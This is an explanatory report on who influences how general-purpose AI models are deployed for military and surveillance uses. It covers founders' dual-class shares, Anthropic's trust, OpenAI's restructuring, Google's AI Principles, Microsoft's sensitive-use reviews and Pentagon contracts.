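# How employees, founders and citizens influence the uses of AI products

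## Dual use and the points at which an AI product's use is decided

The best-known AI products are general-purpose. A company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains one large model on text, images and computer code, then sells access to it through a chatbot, a programming interface or a negotiated contract. A hospital and an army can use the same model. Whether they may use it, and for what, depends on decisions about deployment, which means making a model available to particular people, for particular purposes, under particular restrictions. The company makes most of these decisions, but other people try to influence them: founders who control the company, staff who build the product, customers, shareholders, and citizens acting through courts, elections and campaigns. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon) over military uses of Anthropic's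 model Claude reached the courts.

### Two senses of dual use

The narrow sense of "dual use" comes from export-control law. In the United States, a dual-use item is one with civil applications as well as military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones, according to *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR*, by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). European Union law has much the same definition and expressly includes software. According to EUR-Lex's *dual use export controls*, exporters need authorisation for anything on an EU list that runs from nuclear materials to lasers and computers. They also need authorisation for unlisted dual-use goods if the buyer intends them for certain ends, such as chemical weapons or military use in a country under an arms embargo.

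In its broad sense, "dual use" covers any technology that can do good or harm. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, object that this includes kitchen knives, although nobody holds a knife-maker responsible for a stabbing. They propose to reserve the term for technologies with a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm, through malice or negligence. The 2023 US executive order on AI, no longer in force, similarly described "dual-use foundation models" by the serious risks they posed, such as helping non-experts to make biological weapons. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) borrowed that description and noted that no standard definition of a dual-use AI capability existed.

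Neither sense fits the disputes well. In its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic defended restrictions on fully autonomous lethal weapons and mass domestic surveillance, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. The weapons are plainly military, but a civilian agency could carry out the surveillance on its own, so a test that covers only military use would miss it.

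### Why a model is harder to classify than a centrifuge

A uranium centrifuge is dual-use too, since it can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that inspectors can physically check the facilities that house centrifuges and the material that flows in and out. A pathogen has a name and a genome, so a regulator can list it and restrict the laboratories that hold it.

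A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights or parameters, and nothing in the file specifies what the model is for. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024), written at OpenAI, analyses this problem with two concepts from the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell civilian from military use. Integration is how widely a technology has spread through both sectors. Technologies with low distinguishability and high integration are the hardest to monitor, and Hickey puts general-purpose models in this category. He also considers the cost of conversion, which is the time and money needed to turn a civilian capability into a military one. General-purpose models need little of either. For example, a customer-support model can do intelligence analysis, and a medical-diagnosis model can help with battlefield triage.

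Lawmakers have mostly relied on proxies. In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of the most advanced closed models, using a threshold of 10²⁶ computing operations in training. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, before its main obligations took effect (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity?*, 2026). Such a threshold measures how much computation went into a model, not how people use it. Other definitions are based on output. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that few legal definitions capture generality. Singapore's framework, for instance, covers a small tool that generates content but excludes a general model that does not.

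### One model, three jobs

LLaVA is a family of models that take a picture and a question and answer in words. Each model combines an existing language model with an existing image encoder.

For disaster relief, the operator shows the model satellite pictures from before and after an earthquake and asks how badly a building was damaged. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested LLaVA-OneVision and several other models on such tasks. The models were better at assessing visible damage than at counting buildings or identifying a building's use. A little extra training improved the damage assessments. *RAPID* (2026) describes a system of cooperating models designed to assess damage without task-specific training.

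For border surveillance, the operator would feed in frames from a tower or a drone and ask how many people are on foot and which way they are heading. This is only an illustration, but it needs no new kind of ability.

For target selection, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a related model, LLaVA-NeXT, to name eleven kinds of object in radar images, most of them military vehicles. They froze the original parameters and added 4.2 million new ones, 0.0554% of the total. Tehrani and colleagues used the same technique, low-rank adaptation, for their disaster work. The training used 3,112 images and one graphics card, which indicates how little data and hardware such a conversion needs. The best version named about 98% of the test images correctly, and later saved versions averaged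 about 96%. These results are a poor guide to performance on a battlefield, because the test images came from the same 1990s collection as the training images.

A small change in a model's parameters can change its behaviour a good deal. When Ramirez and colleagues asked a version of LLaVA-NeXT trained on captions whether a vehicle had wheels or tracks, it nearly always answered with one of its stock captions. But nobody could have predicted how the model would be used by inspecting the original.

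The same pattern appears in the software around the models. The Maven Smart System is a Pentagon platform, built mainly by the data company Palantir, that gathers sensor data onto one map. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military deploys Maven Smart System for Hurricane Helene disaster response* reports that the military used it in October 2024 to track road closures and find areas still without supplies. In 2025 the command responsible for North America linked its Maven system to an Army data platform for border security, according to Smith (2025), in *Army, NORTHCOM Link Palantir AI Systems to Strengthen Border Security*. Mills (2026), in *Advancing the frontline*, describes Army data scientists building a forecasting model inside Maven, a statistical regression rather than an image-and-text model, to show where radar units and reaction forces should go along the Mexican border. According to CSIS,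 US forces used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, with Claude supplying the platform's language functions. To order a strike, the user picks an object that the software has flagged and compares the available weapons by distance and fuel. The three jobs differ in the data fed into Maven, who has a login and what those people do with the output.

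### Seven decisions

If the model does not determine how it is used, a series of choices around it must do so. These choices usually come in the order below, though they can overlap and companies divide the work differently.

Developers first shape an AI product's use during training, when they choose what the model learns and which requests it should refuse. Customers may try to influence these choices. Biddle (2026) reports in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* that the Pentagon wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

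The next decision point is release, when the main choice is between hosting a model and publishing its weights. A company that hosts the model on servers it controls can monitor and withdraw it. Once the weights are public, anyone can run a copy, and a licence is almost the only remaining restraint. Ramirez and colleagues mention that many open models carry licences restricting commercial and military use.

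The usage policy is the published list of what customers may not do. A sales contract can tighten or loosen that policy for one customer. An "any lawful use" clause, for example, lets a government do whatever the law permits. Outsiders seldom see these contracts. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) draws on records of the military's dealings with four AI companies, which The Intercept had to sue to obtain.

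Technical filters are programs that screen requests and answers. Their weakness is that the same question can be innocent from one person and dangerous from another. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025) proposes verifying who the user is before deciding what to answer, which would help distinguish a chemist from a poisoner. Verification would help less when the customer is a known government agency and the dispute is about the agency's purposes.

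Monitoring means reviewing records of use afterwards, and it can catch patterns that aren't visible in any single request. Suspension, the last step, cuts off a customer's access. A hosted model can become unavailable very quickly, as happened in June 2026 because of a government requirement. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone. Customers had no warning and no contractual remedy.

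| Decision | Who decides | Who can object | What the objector can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training choices | Research leads and executives | The engineers doing the work | Training data and test results, seldom the eventual customers |
| Release | Executives, sometimes the board or a government | Safety staff, directors, regulators | Test results, before any real use exists |
| Usage policy | Policy and legal staff, executives | Anyone, because the text is public | The wording, but not private exceptions |
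| Sales contract | Executives and the customer | Staff on the deal; outsiders only after a leak or a lawsuit | The terms, but not the daily use |
| Technical filters | Engineers, within the policy and the contract | Engineers, and users whose requests fail | Single requests, with little about who is asking or why |
| Monitoring | Safety and enforcement staff | The same staff, and customers worried about privacy | Staff see flagged conversations and patterns of use; customers see only their own |
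| Suspension | Executives, or a government by order | The customer | The reason the supplier gives |

No one listed in the table sees the whole sequence of decisions. For example, the engineer who works on which requests the model refuses may never learn who bought it, and the lawyer who drafted the contract does not read the prompts.

### Classified networks

The supplier sees even less of how its model is used when the customer runs it on a classified network. Ordinarily, requests go to servers run by the supplier or its cloud partner, so the supplier can filter, log and review them. A classified network has no connection to the public internet, and a copy of the model runs inside it. The requests and answers are also secret, and only people with a security clearance and a reason to read them may do so. The supplier's monitoring staff therefore receive nothing unless the contract provides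 for it and some of them hold clearances. Suspending the customer is also less effective, because closing its account on the supplier's servers does not stop a copy running elsewhere.

Another company may also stand between the AI developer and the user. Claude reached classified networks through Palantir's software, under a partnership announced in November 2024. The public learned from press reports that the military had used Claude in Iran and in the capture of the former Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. In the Maduro case, CSIS could say only that Claude had run through an unspecified Palantir system. A supplier that cannot see how its product is used has to rely mostly on the wording of its contract to limit that use, which probably helps explain why Anthropic and the Pentagon fought so hard over the wording of theirs.

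The same conditions give an established supplier some leverage. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's undersecretary for research, said that integrating a model into classified systems takes so much work that he could not simply activate a few others. That leverage may be temporary, because SpaceX, OpenAI and Google have since agreed to supply AI for classified networks.

### Voice, exit and two kinds of power

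Someone who dislikes one of these decisions can try to change it or can leave. In 1970 the economist Albert Hirschman called these responses voice and exit, and he applied the terms to customers and members of organisations as well as employees. Voice includes petitions and questions at staff meetings, and exit includes resigning, cancelling a subscription or, for a supplier, refusing to renew a contract. A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could credibly leave, but if the people who care most leave first, those who remain complain less.

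*Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) applies the idea to people who work on AI. It opens with advice from Demis Hassabis, head of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, that researchers should "vote with their feet". Exit has an extra drawback for engineers who want to influence the uses of AI products, because once they resign they can no longer see the training data, the test results or the internal arguments.

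Both responses can draw on formal or informal power. Formal power rests on votes, contracts or law, and its holder can ask a court to enforce it. A majority shareholder has formal power, as does a supplier whose contract forbids a use. People with informal power use scarce skills, reputation or publicity to make a decision harder to carry out or more damaging to whoever makes it. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes the influence of AI researchers and engineers to their specialised skills and freedom to move, but also notes signs that their resistance has lessened in recent years. Founders often hold both kinds of power. Most employees have only informal power, which depends on how badly the company needs them.

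Either kind is of little use to people who do not know how a product is being used. Google's staff had no vote on Project Maven, the programme from which the Maven platform grew. According to Belfield's chronology, news of the company's part in it broke in March 2018, some 3,000 employees had signed a letter against it by April, and Google said in June that it would not renew the contract. Most of the staff could not have objected before March because they did not know the company was involved. A supplier whose contract bans some use is in much the same position if that use takes place on a network it cannot see.

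## Founders' control through shares, boards and terms of sale

Founders usually know more about their company's customers than the staff do, and some have enough votes to overrule everyone else in the company. The effect of those votes depends on the steps between a shareholders' meeting and a signed contract, and on what the founders gave up when they raised money or sold the business.

### From a vote to a decision about use

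In an ordinary American company, shareholders elect the directors, usually once a year. The directors appoint the chief executive and can dismiss them by majority vote. The chief executive, or a manager with delegated authority, approves products, usage policies and large contracts. Shareholders do not normally vote on individual contracts, and the board never sees most of them.

Suppose a founder with most of the votes, but no job at the company, wants to stop the sale of a model to a police force. The founder first has to ask the directors to intervene. If they refuse, the founder can elect new directors, who can order the chief executive to drop the contract or appoint someone who will. That could take weeks or months, and by then the police may be using the model. Often the threat of replacement is probably enough, since the directors know the founder would win. A founder who is also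 chief executive can decline to sign, and the votes then make it hard for anyone to dismiss the founder for turning down the money.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the same chain of control at Anthropic. A trust chooses most of the directors, the directors supervise management, and executives and staff decide how to train, deploy, price and moderate Claude. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy.

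### The arithmetic of dual-class shares

Founders normally lose voting power as the company sells new shares to raise money. Dual-class shares slow this down by giving the founders' shares extra votes, often ten each. If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the equity, and each of the founder's shares has *k* votes while every other share has one, the founder's fraction of the votes is

*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

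A founder with 12% of the equity and ten votes a share has 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.88), or about 58%, of the votes, leaving 42% for the shareholders who own the other 88% of the company. With *k* votes a share, the founder keeps a majority as long as their fraction of the equity, *e*, stays above 1/(*k* + 1), which is about 9.1% for ten-vote shares. If the founder sells half the stake and keeps 6%, their share of the votes falls to about 39%.

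Such structures have become common. In the United States, 41% of the companies that listed in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years, according to data from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

The table compares Meta and Alphabet, which owns Google, with the arrangement in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. The voting figures for Alphabet and Meta are approximate and change slightly from year to year.

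| | Alphabet | Meta | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders with special votes | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | Mark Zuckerberg | Seven co-founders, through a company they own |
| Where the votes come from | Ten-vote shares | Ten-vote shares | One share with a fixed percentage of the votes |
| Size of the founders' vote | Slightly more than half, together | About 60% | 50.1% on general matters |
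| Who decides board elections | Page and Brin, if they agree | Zuckerberg | A trust for four of the seven seats, the founders' share for the other three |
| When the power lapses | As the founders sell, since sold shares generally drop to one vote; no end date | The same | When fewer than three founders have remained in their company for 90 days |

Outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta cannot abolish the ten-vote shares by themselves because the founders would outvote them, so the arrangement lasts until the founders sell their shares, die or agree to end it.

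### Anthropic's founders' share and its trust

Anthropic's founders had no extra votes for most of the company's history. In August 2026, The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* described a plan to give the company's leaders extra votes for the first time. The extra votes took effect with the stock-market listing. Anthropic priced the shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began the next day (Anthropic, 2026).

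The founders' share, called Class F, gives no claim on profits. Anthropic seems to have chosen a single share with a fixed vote over ordinary ten-vote stock so that the founders could give away most of their equity and keep control. Each co-founder owns about 240 million ordinary shares, according to Lichtenberg. Since a separate block of 846.8 million shares amounts to about 5% of the company, the seven co-founders together own roughly a tenth. At ten votes a share, that would give them about 53% of the votes today. But each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave the group with about 2% of the company and, at ten votes a share, about 17% of the votes. The Class F share carries 50.1% of the votes however much equity the founders own.

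Any four of the seven founders can decide how to cast that share's votes, as Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no majority forms, the votes are divided in the same proportions as those of the public's shares. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela, the president, are two of the seven, so they need at least two others to form a majority.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects four of the seven directors through another special share, Class T, so the founders cannot choose most of the board through their own share. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They include Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. The founders helped select the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, thinks this could either preserve the company's mission or cast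 doubt on the trustees' independence. He told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

The trust can also lose its board majority when a seat is empty. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, describes the board in early October. One of the trust's directors had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him, so the trust and the shareholders had three directors each. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive would normally break a tie.

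If the chief executive agreed to supply Claude for a use that the trustees opposed, the trustees could not cancel the contract themselves. They could advise against it, and could also replace their directors with people willing to overrule or dismiss him. Frazier could not recall the prospectus explicitly requiring management to defer to the board, even on whether to release a dangerous model.

The Class T share has no end date, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from a close reading that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees other than the co-founders are to receive Class E shares, which carry votes on a few specified matters. Such formal power for staff is unusual, though it gives them no vote on products or customers. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company once enough founders have left and the Class F share has gone.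 The board will then divide into three groups serving staggered three-year terms, according to the Reuters report in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Staggered terms stop an outsider from replacing the whole board at one meeting.

Anthropic's legal form adds a weaker protection. As a public benefit corporation, it must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors who turn down a profitable contract can cite that purpose in their defence. But the purpose doesn't mention any particular use, and Delaware law lets only shareholders with a minimum stake sue over the duty to balance, so a person whom a government watched with the help of Claude could not sue on that ground.

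### DeepMind's terms of sale

Founders who sell their company outright no longer have votes, and can protect a commitment only by writing it into the terms of sale. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman tried this when they sold DeepMind, their London laboratory, to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. By their account, Google agreed that nobody would use DeepMind's technology for military or intelligence purposes, and that Google would create an ethics board to oversee the technology. The companies have not published the agreement, so outsiders do not know its exact wording or what would count as a breach.

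The ethics board reportedly held one informal meeting, in 2015, and then lapsed. Google never named the board's members. DeepMind's founders also negotiated for years for a separate legal structure, including the kind non-profits use, because they thought no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. The founders had little bargaining power because Google already owned the shares, supplied the computers and had covered DeepMind's large losses.

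Conditions of sale have general weaknesses. The sellers can no longer replace the directors, because the buyer now elects them. Usually only the parties to the agreement can sue over a breach, and in this case the people most likely to complain had become the buyer's employees. The product also changes after the sale. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined group builds the Gemini models. It would be hard to say how much of Gemini counts as the technology that Google bought in 2014.

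The military condition in DeepMind's 2014 terms of sale did not stop Google from later selling AI to the military. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance from its AI Principles. In April 2026 it agreed to let the Pentagon use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose (Nolan, 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). None of DeepMind's founders appears to have publicly tried to enforce the 2014 terms.

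On 5 August 2026 Hassabis gave up the title of chief executive and became chair. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, did not appoint a successor with the same title. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president who reports to Pichai and works in California. Hassabis wrote to staff he wanted time to focus on "the big picture". Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan the change would absorb the laboratory further into Google. A Google spokesperson disputed this, saying DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu.

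### The argument for a seat at the table

After the attempt at separation failed, Hassabis argued that safety did not come from governance structures, and that the effort DeepMind had put into negotiating from distrust would be better used to build trust with Google.

There is a reasonable case for this. Only a few companies can pay for the most advanced models, so a researcher who wants to influence those models has to work with one of those companies. A contract or an ethics board can deal only with questions that somebody foresaw, while a trusted executive takes part in hundreds of smaller decisions about research, testing and release. Unlike most employees, the executive also hears about a proposed sale before it happens. If Hassabis had left over the failed talks, Google would have kept the laboratory and lost one of the people most likely to object.

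The objection to this kind of influence is that it binds nobody. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, has called the Pentagon contract the test of Hassabis's bet on trust. Hassabis was DeepMind's chief executive when Google signed the contract, and he had co-written the 2025 post announcing the new AI Principles, which no longer included the weapons pledge. Alex Turner, a safety researcher who later resigned over the deal, says he sent Hassabis a proposal for contract limits and an oversight body. Turner says Hassabis referred him to two senior policy staff, and that nothing came of the proposal before Google signed. Hassabis maintains that DeepMind's principles have not changed.

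Hassabis may have argued against the deal in private, or his presence may have helped to delay such a contract for years. Outsiders cannot check, which is a drawback of relying on private influence. His position at Google may well have affected how the company tests and releases models. But it produced no limit that anyone else could enforce on a large contract that Google's leadership wanted, and any influence it gave him over daily operations shrank when he changed jobs.

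### OpenAI's board and the return of Sam Altman

OpenAI had something close to the structure that DeepMind's founders had sought. It began in 2015 as a non-profit, and when it set up a commercial subsidiary in 2019, the non-profit's board kept control. Microsoft invested billions of dollars without getting a vote on the board. The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Sam Altman, a co-founder and the chief executive, had no controlling block of shares, and the directors could dismiss him.

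On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Many also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Investors pressed for his return too. Altman was back within four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety, as Stokel-Walker recounts.

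The directors had the formal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff. Nearly everyone who knew how to build the models was ready to leave together, and Microsoft had the computers to put them to work. The employees' victory had nothing to do with restricting how customers used the product. They used their power to restore a founder, which weakened the board that was supposed to restrain him.

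### The restructuring of 2025

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the non-profit's control of the business. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge this because they supervise charities. In October 2025 they agreed not to object, after OpenAI accepted conditions. The commercial business became a public benefit corporation, and the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26% of the equity and kept control through special governance rights.

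Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), OpenAI's foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. According to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware also required that the foundation have, within a year, at least two directors who are not on the company's board, including the committee's chair, and that OpenAI give the state's attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board as an observer without a vote.

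Not for Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's original plan, counts 20 concessions. It considers the most important to be a rule that directors must consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests, when making safety and security decisions. According to its comparison of the old and new structures, the non-profit also lost power. Before 2025, the mission took priority over profit in every decision, and the non-profit controlled the business at the management level. Now the mission has priority only in safety and security decisions. The foundation alone can appoint directors, but others can also dismiss them.

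Critics doubt that the foundation will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the foundation's control was "illusory", because nothing showed that the non-profit had ever imposed its values on the business. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did, but she told Stokel-Walker that the many directors who sit on both boards might find it hard not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Normally, an internal group of staff assesses each model's risks, and Altman or someone he designates, not the committee, decides whether it is safe enough to release.

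These powers are better suited to stopping a dangerous model than to blocking a sale to a disputed customer. If the committee believes that a new model would help people make biological weapons, it can stop the release. But if OpenAI sells a model already on the market to an army or an immigration agency, the company may treat the sale as an ordinary commercial decision, in which directors can consider profit. The foundation could still object by replacing the directors, who could then replace the chief executive. The old board used much the same power in 2023, and staff could again threaten to leave.

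### Founder control and ethical commitments

The main argument for founder control is that a company with red lines will sometimes have to refuse money. Ordinary shareholders may punish it for that by electing other directors or supporting a takeover, while founders with a majority of the votes can accept the loss. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in early 2026 without this protection, months before the Class F share existed. The founders who held firm ran the company and had seats on its board, but they had no special votes. At most, the new share might help them refuse again under pressure from public shareholders.

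Alphabet is evidence against the stronger claim. Page and Brin together had enough votes to replace the board when Google dropped its weapons pledge in 2025 and when it signed with the Pentagon in 2026. Brin was also working closely on Google's models, according to DeepMind staff who spoke to Nolan. As far as outsiders can tell, neither man used his votes to stop these decisions. Zuckerberg held a majority of the votes at Meta, and the company still opened its Llama models to American national security agencies in 2024, despite a general ban on military use in the licence. Founders could use their control to protect whatever they wanted at the time, and in these cases it did not preserve the earlier limits.

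Under founder control, a commitment depends largely on one person at Meta, on two at Alphabet, and on four of the seven founders at Anthropic, where a separate trust chooses most of the directors. Spreading power this way reduces the risk that a policy will end because one founder changes their mind, falls ill or leaves. The policy can still change, however. The special shares determine who chooses the directors, and a later group of founders or trustees could decide that responsible development is compatible with a use that the present group refuses. A commitment can also depend on one person without special shares, as at OpenAI, where Altman returned because staff and investors supported him.

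Voting control protects founders only against pressure from shareholders. The pressure on Anthropic in 2026 came from a government that was also its customer. The Pentagon could punish the company without a seat on its board, by no longer buying Claude and by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

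## Principles, usage policies and review committees inside companies

Staff decide on most proposed sales without involving a founder or director. They use written rules and, in harder cases, some form of review. A company's principles are promises about its own conduct, such as what it will build and whom it will supply, while its usage policy binds customers. Managers can rewrite either without asking anyone outside the company. In January 2024, for example, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, though it kept a ban on using its products to develop weapons.

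### One request, from referral to answer

In 2019, Microsoft began reviewing what it calls sensitive uses of AI. Under the company's Responsible AI Standard of 2022, employees must report a proposed system to its Office of Responsible AI if the system could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. The office questions the team proposing the system, sets conditions, and takes new or difficult cases to a wider panel. Senior executives make the final decision. Microsoft counted about 900 such reports between 2019 and 2023.

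In an early case, a California police department asked Microsoft for real-time facial recognition in officers' body cameras and patrol cars. Microsoft considered what would happen when the software made a mistake at a traffic stop. It refused the request after concluding that mistakes would affect women and ethnic minorities more, because the training pictures showed mostly white men. The company's president announced the refusal in April 2019 without naming the department.

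Referral is probably the weakest step, because reviewers see only the deals that people report, and the person best placed to report a deal may be a salesperson who loses money if it is rejected. Few people learn the result of a review. Microsoft publishes only totals and a few examples, so outsiders can't tell how often executives disregard a recommendation.

The procedures that other companies publish deal mostly with releasing models rather than choosing customers. DeepMind's Launch Review forum approves new Google models, and other forums and expert reviewers assess the applications built on them, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). A council of senior managers and Alphabet directors advises on longer-term risks. At OpenAI, an internal staff group compares each model's abilities with thresholds for severe dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

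Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to what a model can do. An opinion piece in Tech Policy Press, *Anthropic's red lines are no substitute for public law*, calls the policy's third version "stripped-down". It quotes Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan as saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Companies have said less about how they review individual deals. In the early 2020s Google Cloud, the division that sells to businesses and governments, described a process in which salespeople submitted custom AI projects for review and a small committee of senior executives had to decide unanimously. If the committee could not agree, the case went to a company-wide council. Since 2024 Anthropic has made exceptions to its usage policy for selected government agencies. It says it considers the agency's legal authority, safeguards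 against misuse and independent oversight. Outsiders know little about who at Anthropic makes these decisions or what other staff hear about them.

### Google's AI Principles, 2018 to 2026

In June 2018, after the staff protest over Project Maven, Google published seven objectives for its AI work and a list of applications it would not pursue. It ruled out weapons, along with any other technology whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. It also ruled out surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, and technology whose purpose contravened international law and human rights. The original list did not ban other technology likely to cause overall harm, but Google promised to proceed only where it believed the benefits substantially outweighed the risks.

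Google never promised to avoid all military work, and it said in the same announcement that it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list, including its bans on weapons and surveillance. SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) reported the change the same day. Google's *Responsible AI* justified the change by saying that AI had become a general-purpose technology that countless organisations build on, and that democracies should lead its development in a competitive world. It also said the company would keep its work consistent with international law and human rights. Google kept the test of weighing benefits against risks, and its current *AI Principles* commit it to models and applications whose "likely overall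 benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks". That wording was still in place on 24 September 2026, according to the *Provision record* (2026) from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

### Advance prohibitions and case-by-case weighing

A reviewer applying a prohibition checks whether a proposed use falls into a forbidden category. If it does, the size of the contract and the merits of the customer don't matter. Weighing a case instead requires the reviewer to estimate how much good and harm the sale would do, and how likely the harm is.

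Suppose a reviewer values the benefit of a contract at 100 units and sees a 2% chance that the customer will use the model in a way that does 2,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 40 units, so the benefit clearly outweighs it. If the chance is 10%, the expected harm is 200 units and the company should refuse. The decision depends on a probability that the reviewer can hardly check, particularly if the customer may use the model for any lawful purpose and will not say which. The people who want the contract also have an incentive to argue for the lower figure.

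Weighing each proposal has advantages over applying a fixed list of banned uses. A flat ban on military targeting might rule out a system that shoots down incoming missiles, which many opponents of autonomous weapons would accept. Nobody can list every bad use in advance, and a reviewer who can only apply a list has no grounds to reject a harmful proposal that isn't on it.

Prohibitions also have gaps that a determined seller can exploit. The 2018 bans alone probably would not have stopped Google's classified contract with the Pentagon in 2026, because Gemini is a general-purpose model whose principal purpose is not to injure people. But opponents would at least have had a text to argue from, and could have pointed to the word "implementation" in it.

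The stronger argument for a prohibition may be that a company can't easily abandon it in secret. The press noticed when Google deleted its list of prohibited uses. But reviewers can gradually give more weight to national security and less to the risk of misuse without changing the published principles or telling anyone outside the committee.

### Google's withdrawal from a drone competition

Google has pulled out of at least one weapons-related project since the change. Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026) reported that the company had entered a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled swarms of autonomous drones. Its proposal was among the successful ones, but on 11 February 2026, a few weeks after submitting it, Google told the government that it was withdrawing. Bloomberg saw records indicating that the decision followed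 an internal ethics review.

According to a longer text of the report, republished in UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*, contestants had to build software that would turn a commander's spoken words, such as "left", into instructions for the swarm. Later stages called for "target-related awareness and sharing" and for work covering "launch to termination".

Officially, Google told the government that it lacked resources. Its spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company preferred to focus on projects where its models were most effective, and did not answer questions about an ethics review. Some employees who had worked on the bid were disappointed. Bloomberg could not determine how many others at Google had known about it.

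The timing suggests that the review mattered, though the records do not prove that it was the reason for the refusal. If it was, the official explanation hid that from the government and the public. A refusal on stated ethical grounds would have set a precedent that employees could cite the next time, whereas a refusal attributed to a lack of resources does not.

About eleven weeks later, news broke that Google had agreed to supply Gemini for classified work. Google's own criteria may explain why the two decisions differed. In the 2025 revision, the company said it would consider whether a project needed custom development or relied on widely available technology, and the 2018 principles included a similar factor. Software for steering a swarm is custom work with an obvious military purpose. After the classified agreement, a Google spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company was providing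 access to existing models, not developing custom ones for the Pentagon, and that it still opposed AI for domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.

This distinction makes sense for a company that sells standard tools, because a company that builds a custom weapon is more directly responsible for what it does. It works less well for a general-purpose model, which can do many military jobs with little or no adaptation. A review that is strict about custom work and lenient about general access will flag the drone project and approve the larger contract, even though the customer may use the general model in ways that are just as troubling.

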